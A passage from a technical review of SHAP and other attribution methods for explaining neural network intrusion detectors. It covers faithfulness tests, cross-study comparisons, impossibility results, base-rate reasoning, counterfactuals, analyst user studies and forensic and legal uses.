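$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x) = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \dots, x_k = 0),$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the $k$ features that the explainer ranked highest. The faster this score falls as $k$ grows, the better the explanation.

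Removing a feature means replacing its value, so the tester, like SHAP, has to choose replacement values. In the invented detector, $f = 0.1 + 0.5\,s + 0.4\,s\,(1-l)$, the alert has errors ($s=1$) and no login ($l=0$), so setting $l$ to zero changes nothing. An all-zero background gave the login flag no credit for the same reason. Using SHAP's own background values avoids this problem but favours SHAP over explainers that used another reference. Either way, the altered row may be an impossible flow, as El-Mahmoud and colleagues noted of their own test.

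A test that removes one feature at a time can also reject a correct explanation when features are redundant. Suppose a detector scores $0.1 + 0.8\max(s_1, s_2)$, where the error rates $s_1$ and $s_2$ are both 1 in the alert and 0 in the background. Each rate correctly gets a SHAP value of 0.4, but removing either one alone leaves the score at 0.9.

A second test uses many random subsets of features. For each subset $B$, the tester adds up the SHAP values in $B$, replaces those features with baseline values to get $x_B$, and computes the correlation

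$$\mathrm{corr}_B\Big(\sum_{i \in B}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_B)\Big).$$

For the alert in the invented detector, with the quiet logged-in flow as the baseline, the three possible subsets have SHAP totals of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9. Replacing them with their baseline values lowers the score by 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9. The correlation is 0.96, so even exact SHAP values may not correlate perfectly with the score drops when features interact. The test also ignores scale, since multiplying every SHAP value by ten leaves the correlation unchanged. If the detector's probability for its label is so close to 1 that replacing a few features barely changes it, the correlation depends on tiny differences.

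Monotonicity tests add features back in order of importance. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022), which compares explainers on security tasks, treats steady improvement as a sign that the explainer found the relevant features. But an exact explanation can fail this test, because some features lower the label's score. If three features with no interactions have SHAP values of +0.5, −0.2 and +0.1, the score rises, falls and rises again as they are added back in that order.

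Another option is to retrain the detector without the top features, as Arreche and Abdallah (2025) did with a deep neural network on three intrusion datasets in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*. Retraining avoids impossible flows because the new detector never receives the removed columns. But it measures how much accuracy on the dataset depends on having a feature, not how much the original detector used it. When Arreche and Abdallah removed the features that one explainer ranked highest on CIC-IDS2017, accuracy stayed level or even rose. They suggest that all the features contribute about equally, but accuracy would also hold up if the remaining columns included near-duplicates of the removed ones.

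Finally, testers can compare a ranking with features that people have marked as relevant, as Tritscher and colleagues did with fraud records. But such marks don't show what the detector learned. Warnecke and colleagues found that features unrelated to security strongly influenced the predictions of all four systems they examined, so a faithful explanation of any of them must give high ranks to features that experts would consider irrelevant.

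### An LSTM that sorts real alerts

In *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues applied most of these tests to an LSTM. Their data were alerts that Suricata, a signature-based system, raised over 60 days in early 2022 at the security operations centre of Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) in Estonia. Analysts had labelled groups of these alerts as important or irrelevant, where irrelevant covers both false alarms and minor threats such as routine scans for old vulnerabilities.

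The LSTM had to reproduce those labels. Kalakoti and colleagues drew 10,000 alert groups of each kind, trained the LSTM on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. It labelled 3,985 of the 4,000 test groups correctly.

The LSTM's inputs are attributes of alerts rather than flow features, including the number of alerts in a group, how often the signature fires per day, ports, and dozens of scores for how closely the group resembles earlier ones. Another input, SCAS, records whether a separate clustering algorithm labeled the group an outlier. The results therefore show how well explainers work on an LSTM that sorts alerts, and may not carry over to one that takes packet sizes and error rates as input.

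Kalakoti and colleagues scored four explainers on 2,000 alerts. The faithfulness column gives the mean correlation, with its standard deviation in brackets. Rank accuracy is the share of five analyst-chosen features that appear in the explainer's top five.

| Explainer | Faithfulness | Monotonicity | Sensitivity to small changes (lower is better) | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 (0.27) | 78% | 0.001 | 0.68 |
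| LIME | 0.42 (0.18) | 60% | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 (0.29) | 64% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 (0.38) | 74% | 0.18 | 0.34 |

DeepLIFT led on every measure except conciseness, where integrated gradients spread their credit over slightly fewer features. SHAP had the second-lowest sensitivity to small changes but a mediocre faithfulness score. That score's standard deviation of 0.29 means that the correlation was near zero or negative for some alerts.

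The gap of 0.36 between SHAP and DeepLIFT probably comes from their reference data or their software, because the "SHAP" in this comparison is DeepExplainer, a close relative of DeepLIFT. The gap is therefore not good evidence that Shapley values are less faithful than DeepLIFT. Kalakoti and colleagues don't state which references they used, but they print one SHAP explanation with a base value of 0.025. The average output over a balanced mix of alerts would be about 0.5, so the background must have consisted almost entirely of alerts that the LSTM considered irrelevant. They also worked in PyTorch, where DeepExplainer probably doesn't support the built-in LSTM layer, and they report no additivity check.

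Significance tests don't settle the matter either. Every pairwise difference had a p-value below 0.001, but with 2,000 alerts, even LIME's small lead over SHAP (0.42 to 0.40) is statistically significant. All 2,000 explanations come from one trained LSTM, so the p-values don't reflect variation between training runs.

The analysts named five features: the number of signature matches per day, the signature's identifier, the similarity of that identifier to others in the cluster, the overall similarity score and SCAS. On average, SHAP placed 2.4 of these in its top five and DeepLIFT placed 3.4. The LSTM had about 42 inputs, going by the dataset's description, so a random list of five would contain about 0.6 of the analysts' features on average. Three of the top four features in SHAP's global ranking were on the analysts' list.

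A related measure, relevance mass accuracy, is much less informative. It divides the sum of the SHAP values of the analysts' features by the sum of all SHAP values, which can be close to zero because positive and negative values cancel. If the analysts' features total +0.50 and the rest −0.49, the ratio is 50. DeepLIFT's scores on this measure have a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 25, so the mean is uncertain by about 0.6. The other explainers scored between 0.59 and 0.65, a difference smaller than that uncertainty.

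Kalakoti and colleagues treat the explainers' agreement with the analysts as validation of the explainers. This agreement is some evidence that the LSTM uses sensible inputs, because an explainer that returned arbitrary features wouldn't match the analysts so often. But it doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful, because faithfulness depends on what the LSTM uses, not on what the analysts look at. The two probably overlap here, because analysts at the same centre produced the labels, very likely with these five attributes in mind.

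### Why earlier comparisons rank the explainers differently

Integrated gradients ranked last for faithfulness in the Tallinn comparison but first in two earlier ones. Warnecke and colleagues tested six explainers on four neural networks. Drebin+ and Mimicus+ are feedforward networks that detect malicious Android apps and malicious PDF files, respectively. DAMD is a CNN that takes Android bytecode as input, and VulDeePecker is an LSTM network that detects vulnerabilities in source code. The scores below are areas under the descriptive-accuracy curve, so lower is better.

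| Explainer | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD (CNN) | VulDeePecker (LSTM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes credit backwards through the layers much as DeepLIFT does, but without a reference flow. KernelSHAP was the worst of the six explainers on three systems and second worst on DAMD.

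The size of the inputs probably explains much of this. Drebin+ has thousands of features and some DAMD inputs have more than 500,000, so a sampling method can try only a tiny fraction of the coalitions. For one harmless Android app, KernelSHAP returned an explanation of all zeros. Warnecke and colleagues attribute this to random changes that never switched the label, so the regression had nothing to fit. An NSL-KDD row has only 41 features, so KernelSHAP should do better there.

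The replacement values may also have helped integrated gradients. Warnecke and colleagues removed features by setting them to zero or to a neutral instruction or token, and they give a row of zeros as an example starting point for integrated gradients. An explainer that measures features relative to zero has an advantage in a test that sets features to zero.

Bhusal and colleagues compared explainers on an LSTM that finds anomalies in system logs, a PDF malware classifier and two image classifiers. Averaged over these tasks, the faithfulness correlation was 0.78 for integrated gradients, 0.67 for DeepLIFT, 0.22 for LIME and 0.17 for SHAP (the sampling method). GradientSHAP, which estimates SHAP values from gradients, scored 0.75. The gap between the two SHAP methods suggests that the estimator matters far more than the Shapley formula.

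Another of their measures replaces the detector's weights with random numbers and compares the explanations before and after. The explanations should differ, because the detector has changed. Bhusal and colleagues describe the score as a correlation between the two explanations and treat a higher value as better. If that description is accurate, the 0.99 for integrated gradients is a bad result, because the explanation hardly depended on what the model had learned, and SHAP's 0.58 is the better score.

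Bhusal and colleagues warn that numerical scores alone can mislead. Occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time and records the change in output, scored 0.68 for faithfulness but missed features that usually indicate a malicious PDF. They count this as a poor explanation with a good score, but it could equally be a correct explanation of a classifier that had learned something odd. In the log example, about half the explainers ranked the first event of a sequence highest. This surprised a security expert with over ten years of experience, who thought a different event should rank highest. Although the expert knew the logs, nobody knew which event the LSTM had used.

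Studies on intrusion data also use different names for the same explainer. In 2024, Arreche, Guntur and colleagues presented E-XAI, a framework that scores SHAP and LIME with six measures on three intrusion datasets and seven kinds of model. They concluded that both explainers needed improvement before being used in production. Arreche and Abdallah then applied the same six measures to integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT. For DeepLIFT they ran the SHAP library's DeepExplainer, which Kalakoti and colleagues call SHAP.

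| Study | Inputs | What ran under the name SHAP | Faithfulness test | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | Apps, PDFs, source code | KernelSHAP | Replace top features, no retraining | Integrated gradients |
| Bhusal and colleagues | Logs, PDFs, images | Sampling method | Correlation with change in output | Integrated gradients |
| *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* | Alert attributes | DeepExplainer | Correlation with change in output | DeepLIFT |
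| Arreche and Abdallah | Flow records | None (DeepExplainer ran as "DeepLift") | Retrain without top features | LRP |

Arreche and Abdallah also ranked features globally in two ways. For DeepExplainer, they took the order from SHAP's summary plot, which uses absolute values. For LRP and integrated gradients, they added up the signed scores over all flows. Positive and negative scores can cancel in that sum, which could explain why accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 didn't fall when they removed LRP's top features. They still credit LRP with good descriptive accuracy on that dataset.

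In another test, they varied the two top-ranked features of a flow from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and checked whether the label changed, using 100 flows of each class. With DeepExplainer's ranking, this changed the label of every brute-force and web attack in CIC-IDS2017 but of only 3% of the denial-of-service flows in NSL-KDD. The low figure need not mean that the ranking was wrong, because NSL-KDD has four SYN error rates, and changing two of them leaves two that still indicate a flood. The high figures aren't conclusive either, because a detector may drop a rare label after almost any change to its input. Changing two randomly chosen features as a control would have shown how much the ranking contributed.

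### Formal explanations on CIC-IDS2017

All of these tests sample the detector's behaviour. *Extending XReason* (Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar, 2025) compares SHAP with provable explanations. The tool translates the thresholds in an ensemble of decision trees into logical variables. A solver then searches for an abductive explanation, a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the label whatever values the other features take.

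Jemaa and colleagues used LightGBM, which is not a neural network. They trained it on 20,655 records from a reduced version of CIC-IDS2017 with 18 features, and its accuracy and related scores were between 90% and 93%. For each flow, they ranked the features in the formal explanation 1 and all others 2, then compared this ranking with SHAP's. The Spearman correlation ranged from −0.28 to 0.59, with a mean of 0.14. LIME's mean correlation with the formal ranking was 0.18.

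The mean correlation of 0.14 is low, but it could not have reached 1, because SHAP orders 18 features while the formal ranking has only two levels. If the formal explanation contains three features and SHAP ranks exactly those three highest, the correlation is only about 0.65. With nine features, the same agreement gives 0.87, the highest possible value. SHAP's best result of 0.59 may therefore be close to full agreement.

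SHAP also differs from the solver in that it divides the score among the features, while an abductive explanation concerns only the label. Suppose the invented detector raises an alert above 0.5. With $s=1$ the score is at least 0.6 whether or not the user is logged in, so $s$ alone guarantees the alert and $l$ is in no minimal set. If the threshold is 0.7, the alert needs both values, so the explanation includes $l$. The SHAP value of $l$ is 0.2 in both cases because the calculation doesn't use the threshold.

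A flow can also have several minimal sets. With the score $0.1 + 0.8\max(s_1, s_2)$ and a threshold of 0.5, either error rate is enough by itself. If the solver returns $s_1$, the formal ranking places $s_2$ no higher than features that the detector ignores, while SHAP gives the two rates equal credit. Jemaa and colleagues call the formal explanations 100% correct, which is true of the guarantee, but a SHAP value that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong.

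### One SHAP value, opposite behaviour

Even exact SHAP values leave a lot about the detector undetermined. *The Attribution Impossibility* presents a result about rankings across equally good models, with a proof verified in the proof-checking language Lean. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit that applies to a single model in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is what this reference calls additivity. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem concerns the detector's behavior near the flow, such as whether a slightly higher error rate would raise the score.

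A positive SHAP value doesn't mean that increasing a feature would raise the detector's score. For example, two detectors might each take the error rate $s$ as their only input. The flow being explained has $s=0.5$, and the background flow has $s=0$. Detector A scores $0.1 + s$. Detector B's score rises linearly from 0.1 at $s=0$ to 0.8 at $s=0.4$, then falls by 0.2 for every further 0.1 increase in $s$. Both score 0.6 on the flow and 0.1 on the background, so $s$ has a SHAP value of 0.5 in both. If $s$ increases to 0.6, however, A's score rises to 0.7 and B's falls to 0.4. A third detector could score 0.6 at both $s=0$ and $s=0.5$, giving $s$ a SHAP value of zero, even if its score varied sharply around $s=0.5$.

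Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this construction. For any local behaviour and any attribution value, they can build a model that has both, as long as the model family is rich enough to bend away from the flow. Neural networks with ReLU layers are. Suppose an analyst uses attributions to decide between two candidate behaviours. Let sensitivity and specificity be the guaranteed rates of correct answers, in the worst case, when the one or the other is true. The theorem states that

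$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is what guessing achieves. A coin flip, for instance, gives 0.5 for both.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether SHAP fails only in worst cases like B, which training may never produce. They first took the simple family $ax^n - x$ with a random coefficient $a$, and found that for some backgrounds the sign of the attribution contradicts the model's slope in at least a quarter of cases. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard tabular and image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, about as well as guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method did better on images.

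A stronger reply is that SHAP values compare the flow with the background and were never meant to describe small changes. In the one-input example, the error rate's SHAP value of 0.5 is exactly how far both detectors' outputs would drop if the error rate returned to 0. This defence weakens once features interact. In the two-feature alert, the error rate's SHAP value is 0.7, but the actual drop is 0.9.

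The theorem also has exceptions. Attributions identify a linear model, and the plain gradient is reliable for very small changes. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changes of interest. Their experiments used 20 copies of an example with one feature varied. An analyst could vary an alert's error-rate feature in the same way, which would take 20 detector runs, far fewer than KernelExplainer needs. However, changing one feature alone can again produce impossible flows.

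### Credit for features that cannot matter

Huang and Marques-Silva criticize Shapley values using formal explanations, in which a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they show that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature and non-zero for an irrelevant one, even in the same explanation. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they prove that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions (those with only yes-or-no inputs and outputs) of any number of variables.

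Two features are enough if the output is a raw score, which can exceed 1. Let $u$ be 1 if a flow uses an unusual port, and let a detector give these scores:

| | $u=1$ | $u=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s=1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $s=0$ | 0 | 4 |

The flow to explain has $s=1$ and $u=1$. Its score is 1, and $s=1$ guarantees that score whatever the port, so $s$ is relevant and $u$ is not. With the four possible flows as background data, the base value is 1.5. Keeping only $s$ gives 1, keeping only $u$ gives an average of 0.5, and keeping both gives 1. The SHAP values are

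$$\phi_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-1.5) + (1-0.5)\big] = 0, \qquad \phi_u = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.5-1.5) + (1-1)\big] = -0.5.$$

The feature that determines the score has a SHAP value of zero, because adding it first lowers the average score and adding it last raises the average by the same amount. The port receives the entire attribution, even though it does not affect this flow's score as long as $s=1$.

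*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) proposes that the problem comes from including coalitions that shouldn't count. Any group of players may form in a game, but in an explanation, the coalition that keeps only $u$ brings in flows with $s=0$, the only flows in which the port matters. The paper concludes that the theory and every tool based on it are fundamentally flawed.

Whether the example counts as a failure depends on what relevance means. SHAP's defenders can answer with the argument Janzing and colleagues made for interventional replacement, which predates these papers. On their view, a SHAP value has to be zero only for a feature that the detector ignores everywhere. This detector uses the port, which determines whether the score is 0 or 4 when $s=0$. The value of −0.5 correctly reflects that $u=1$ lowers the average score over the background. On this reading, Huang and Marques-Silva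 have shown that dividing a score difference among features is a different task from finding the features that guarantee a prediction.

That answer justifies the arithmetic but not the usual interpretation. An analyst who sees a bar of −0.5 for the port and no bar for the error rate would check the port first. The defence is strongest when each feature pushes the detector's score in only one direction, since the value for $s$ is zero only because its effects have opposite signs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how common functions with these defects are, so nobody knows how often trained CNN or LSTM detectors have them.

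## Can an attribution justify acting on an alert?

Blocking a machine can stop an attack, but it can also cut off a customer or take a hospital's server offline. An analyst who orders a block because of an alert relies on three claims: that certain features produced the detector's score, that the flow is an attack, and that blocking the machine will do more good than harm. SHAP values can support only the first. Even exact and stable values are computed from the flow record that the detector has already used, so they add no new observation of the traffic.

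### A million flows a day

Suppose a network carries a million flows a day and 0.1% of them are attacks. The detector catches 99% of the attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of the benign flows. That gives 990 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, so the probability that any one alert is real is

$$\frac{990}{990 + 9{,}990} \approx 0.09.$$

SHAP gives an equally complete breakdown for each of the 10,980 alerts, whether the flow is a flood or a nightly backup. The breakdown of a false alarm can be correct, because its features did raise the score. If the analyst explains only alerts, the ten missed attacks get no breakdown. Tolay tried to narrow this gap by also explaining some flows labelled benign.

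Malicious items can be a minority in real queues. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) used 93 randomly selected emails that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious.

A SHAP breakdown could still raise the 9% probability that an alert is real if true and false alerts tended to have different breakdowns. Suppose the error rate ranks first in 80% of the true alerts and 20% of the false ones. Among alerts with that ranking, 792 are real and 1,998 are false, so the probability rises to 28%. If the error rate ranks first in 80% of both groups, the probability stays at 9%. A single SHAP plot can't show which case applies, so the analyst needs past alerts with known outcomes.

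Evidence from outside the flow record can do much more than an attribution to justify acting on an alert. Suppose 10% of alerts are real, and a suspicious entry appears in the target machine's log for 90% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms. An alert with such an entry is then real about 90% of the time.

The decision to block also depends on costs. If a missed attack costs $C_a$, blocking a benign flow costs $C_b$ and the probability of an attack is $p$, blocking is worthwhile when

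$$p\,C_a > (1-p)\,C_b.$$

At $p = 0.09$, blocking is justified only if the attack would do at least about ten times as much harm as a mistaken block. About a ninth as much harm is enough at $p = 0.90$. The right decision may therefore differ between a guest's laptop and a payment server, even if their flow records, scores and SHAP values are identical.

### Which change would cancel the alert?

SHAP values can also mislead an analyst about the alert threshold. If the invented detector, $f = 0.1 + 0.5\,s + 0.4\,s\,(1-l)$, raises an alert above 0.5, an alert with errors and no login ($s=1$, $l=0$) scores 1.0.

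| Change to the alert | New score | Alert? | SHAP value, quiet background | SHAP value, outage background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate from 1 to 0 | 0.1 | no | 0.7 | 0 |
| Login from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | yes | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With the outage flow as background, SHAP gives all the credit to the login and a value of 0 to the error rate. Yet removing the errors cancels the alert, and changing the login does not. Both SHAP values are correct, but they explain why this flow scored higher than the outage flow, whose score of 0.6 (the base value) is already above the alert threshold.

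A counterfactual explanation answers the question about the threshold directly. It is the smallest change to the input that changes the decision:

$$x' = \arg\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the alert threshold and $d$ measures the size of the change. Without a login, the score is $0.1 + 0.9\,s$, so the alert disappears once the error rate is 0.44 or lower. With a login, the score is $0.1 + 0.5\,s$, and an error rate of 0.8 is low enough.

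Counterfactuals need no background data, but the analyst has to choose the distance $d$, which also affects the answer. If changing the login counts as a large change, the nearest counterfactual lowers the error rate to 0.44. If it counts as a small change, the nearest counterfactual adds a login and lowers the error rate to 0.8. The search can also return an impossible flow unless it enforces the constraints between features.

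Counterfactuals can make a shortcut feature easier to notice. The earlier detector, $f = 0.05 + 0.6\,t + 0.3\,s$, had learned to recognize the afternoon of the attacks and scored an attack at 0.95. Removing the errors lowers the score to 0.65, which is still an alert, but moving the flow to another day lowers it to 0.35, which is not. An analyst who reads that the alert depends on the date has a good reason to distrust the detector. But the counterfactual describes only the detector. If the shortcut were less obvious than the date, such as a packet size specific to the testbed, the analyst might accept it as a valid reason for the alert.

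### From an explanation to a blocking rule

Some researchers want to turn explanations into rules that a firewall or signature-based system can apply. In *XAI-SOH-FL*, Aslam, Hassan and colleagues (2026) trained a CNN on CIC-IDS2017 with federated learning, in which several gateways share model updates but not their traffic. They ran KernelSHAP with 100 background flows, and flow duration ranked first, with a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.34. They suggest that administrators translate such rankings directly into detection rules, such as an alert on every flow longer than some threshold.

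The ranking doesn't contain the threshold. The 0.34 is an amount of score and can't be converted to seconds. In the invented detector, the mean absolute values over three flows were 0.4 for the error rate and 0.07 for the login, and neither number gives the thresholds of 0.44 and 0.8. No single threshold on the error rate can replace that detector, because at an error rate of 0.6, a flow without a login scores 0.64 and raises an alert, but a flow with a login scores 0.40 and doesn't.

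Taking absolute values also removes the direction of a feature's effect. Aslam and colleagues explain the high rank of flow duration by noting that attacks produce unusually long or short flows, so a rule that catches only long flows would miss attacks with short flows. The rule would also depend on the flow meter's time limit. To set a threshold, an administrator has to vary the duration, watch the detector's score, and then count the false alarms the resulting rule causes on labelled traffic.

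Wei, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *XNIDS* that SHAP and LIME suit intrusion detectors badly because both explainers vary only the current input, although many detectors also use earlier ones, and because they treat features as independent. The first objection doesn't apply when SHAP explains a whole window of flows.

Wei and colleagues' explainer first looks for a short history that reproduces the detector's score. It doubles the number of past inputs when the score moves too far from the original and halves it when the score stays close, up to a fixed number of attempts. It then drops the inputs from one host or one protocol at a time and checks that the score stays close to the original. Next, it creates variations of the remaining inputs, with more for recent ones, and fits a linear function with a penalty that selects groups of related features and then features within each group.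 Wei and colleagues tested it on four detectors, including Kitsune and an LSTM that detects bots, and report better fidelity, sparsity, completeness and stability than earlier explainers.

The important features don't determine how broad a rule should be. If the explanation consists of one IP address, TCP and a port number, a rule that matches only this exact flow will miss the attacker's next connection, while a rule that blocks all TCP traffic will stop the attack but also prevent most of the organisation's work. Wei and colleagues therefore add a scope and security constraints to each rule, then translate it for the firewalls iptables and Pfsense, OpenFlow switches and the web proxy Squid. In their two example rules against a SYN flood, the OpenFlow rule drops SYN packets from one address and expires after 60 seconds, while the iptables rule limits the rate of SYN packets without specifying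 an address.

If a system automatically wrote one rule per alert, the detector's false alarms would also become rules. On the invented network, it would write about ten rules against benign traffic for every rule against an attack. More accurate explanations would make this worse in one respect, because a rule that captures why a benign flow scored highly will block similar benign flows more reliably.

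Another approach is to give analysts advice. Islam and Saha (2026) argue in *From Detection to Response* that even accurate detectors leave analysts without a next step. Their system passes the output of three neural networks to a language model, which drafts a response report using retrieved documents. These reports scored higher on automated metrics than reports written without the documents, but such metrics don't measure whether analysts who follow the advice make better decisions.

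### What analysts do with explanations

In practice, a person usually reviews an alert before anything is blocked. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners between late 2021 and September 2022 for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023). Fifteen thought highlighted features, the kind of explanation SHAP produces, would be helpful, although only three had seen them in a security tool. Some wanted to use them to check whether the model was right, and others to learn more about the event.

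None of this replaced an investigation. One participant said, "I don't know anyone who doesn't investigate before reacting." Several worried that explanations would create extra work, or that a wrong explanation would persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Their main complaint about machine learning was the number of false alarms, which an explanation doesn't reduce.

Interviews record what people expect to find useful, but researchers have to measure decisions to learn whether explanations improve them. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes such studies as scant. Neither the 15-person survey by Ayan and colleagues nor Kalakoti and colleagues' comparison of SHAP with analysts' chosen features measured decisions.

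In the closest test of this question, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, asked 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, to classify 12 alerts from the HIKARI-2021 dataset. The participants saw SHAP values for and against each class, without a recommended answer. When they saw all the features, they classified 65.4% of the alerts correctly and took 187 seconds per alert. When an assistant selected the relevant features for them, accuracy rose to 86.5% and the time fell to 142 seconds. When they could switch between the two views, accuracy was again 65.4%, but this condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed.

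The improvement can't be credited to SHAP itself, because all three conditions apparently included SHAP. Singh and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each set of features, so the classifier changed along with the features. Each condition contained one false alarm, a benign flow labelled as an attack. None of the 13 participants recognised it when shown all the features and their SHAP values, but seven did when shown the selected features. On the invented network, false alarms make up 91% of the alerts. Even at 142 seconds each, the day's 10,980 alerts would take 433 hours of work.

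*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compares decisions made with and without explanations, although on fraud, credit, health and income data rather than network traffic. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases, each with a model's score and either no explanation or one of eight versions of Shapley values. None of the eight reliably improved accuracy or saved time on difficult cases, and three clearly raised confidence. With conditional replacement, for instance, the odds of a correct decision were 0.99 times those without an explanation, but the odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times as high. Ordinary interventional replacement did not significantly change either. Participants were wrong much more often when the model's score was far from the truth, so the explanations did not protect them from the model's mistakes.

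Standard tests of explanation quality didn't predict which explanations analysts found useful. Explanations that scored well on faithfulness, or that concentrated the credit on a few features, were not clearer to the analysts, and the concentrated ones lowered the analysts' confidence.

Bono's trial measured over-reliance among security analysts, using written rationales instead of SHAP values. It randomly assigned 167 analysts to three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails. The control group worked alone. The second group saw the verdicts and short rationales of Microsoft's phishing agent, with suspicious emails at the front of the queue. The third group got the same order but no sign of the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and attaching a plausible rationale, such as giving a fake Microsoft 365 message the rationale for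 a genuine one.

| Email | Wrong decisions, verdict and rationale shown | Wrong decisions, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent correct | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, agent correct | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, agent wrongly flags it | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, agent wrongly clears it | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly cleared malicious emails, analysts who saw its reasons missed nearly three times as many as the control group. They were not significantly more likely than the control group to accept its false alarms, but both groups got about half of those wrong. Bono concludes that analysts need not review emails that the agent clears, because they mostly agree with it anyway. Based on the same results, human review also appears to be weak protection against a confident mistake with a plausible explanation.

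Analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute when the emails the agent had cleared were taken off their queue. Shortening and ordering the queue produced about 83% of that gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations produced the other 17%. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

Some evidence supports counterfactual explanations. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) gave 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students 16 simulated alerts each, four for each style of explanation.

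| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Short text | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional text | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The counterfactual panel showed, for example, that the alert would have had lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. It did better than the confidence bar and the text but took the most effort. The combined display scored 4 points higher than counterfactuals, but the difference was not significant. Rajhans included neither SHAP values nor a condition without explanations, so the study doesn't show whether counterfactuals are better than a bar chart of attributions or no explanation.

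*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, also favours counterfactuals because they suggest what to investigate, and reports that many explanations fail in practice because they don't match the concepts analysts use. A SHAP plot lists features such as packet lengths, while analysts think about scans, stolen passwords and infected machines. *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents EXP-SEC, a framework designed to bring explanations closer to analysts' own knowledge. Clearer explanations should save time, but they could also make false alarms more convincing.

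### Attributions as forensic evidence

The standard of proof is higher when an alert leads to a disciplinary case or a trial. Vela and Pellicer (2026) argue in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that forensic reports should present SHAP values as indicators that support an expert's judgement. The values describe a statistical relation between features and a prediction, but they don't establish causes and can't prove that anyone acted with malicious intent.

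In the practical part of their proposal, investigators keep the original traffic data read-only and store its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. They work on copies and log every transformation with its time and the hashes of its input and output. They save each SHAP plot as a versioned file, along with the settings and data that produced it, so that another expert can repeat the analysis.

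Vela and Pellicer's analysis is easier to repeat than one of a CNN or LSTM would be, because it uses XGBoost with the deterministic TreeExplainer. With KernelExplainer or GradientExplainer, an investigator also has to save the random seed and report how much the values vary between seeds.

A reproducible explanation can still come from a poor detector. Vela and Pellicer trained a detector on artificial traffic and tested it on real traffic. Its macro-F1 was 0.96 on CIC-IDS2017, but on the Kitsune data it flagged every attack but had a precision of 0.22, so 78% of its alerts were false. TreeExplainer would produce exact, repeatable SHAP values for each of those false alerts.

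Investigators can also easily read more into the values than they support. Vela and Pellicer suggest report wording that describes a long flow with a high byte rate as consistent with data theft. Their detector only separates malicious from benign flows, so it has no output for data theft, and they also list a high byte rate as a sign of denial of service and brute-force attacks. The attribution supports the claim that the byte rate raised the score, but the investigator needs other evidence to attribute the flow to data theft. Vela and Pellicer acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method with practising examiners.

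### Legal duties to explain

Aslam and colleagues claim that adding SHAP means their detector "satisfies GDPR Article 22 requirements for automated decision transparency". Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, instead gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

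Most automatic blocks probably fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Dropping packets from an attacking server for a minute rarely has such an effect. Suspending an employee's account or cutting off a customer's service might, and the flow records behind such decisions often count as personal data because they contain IP addresses.

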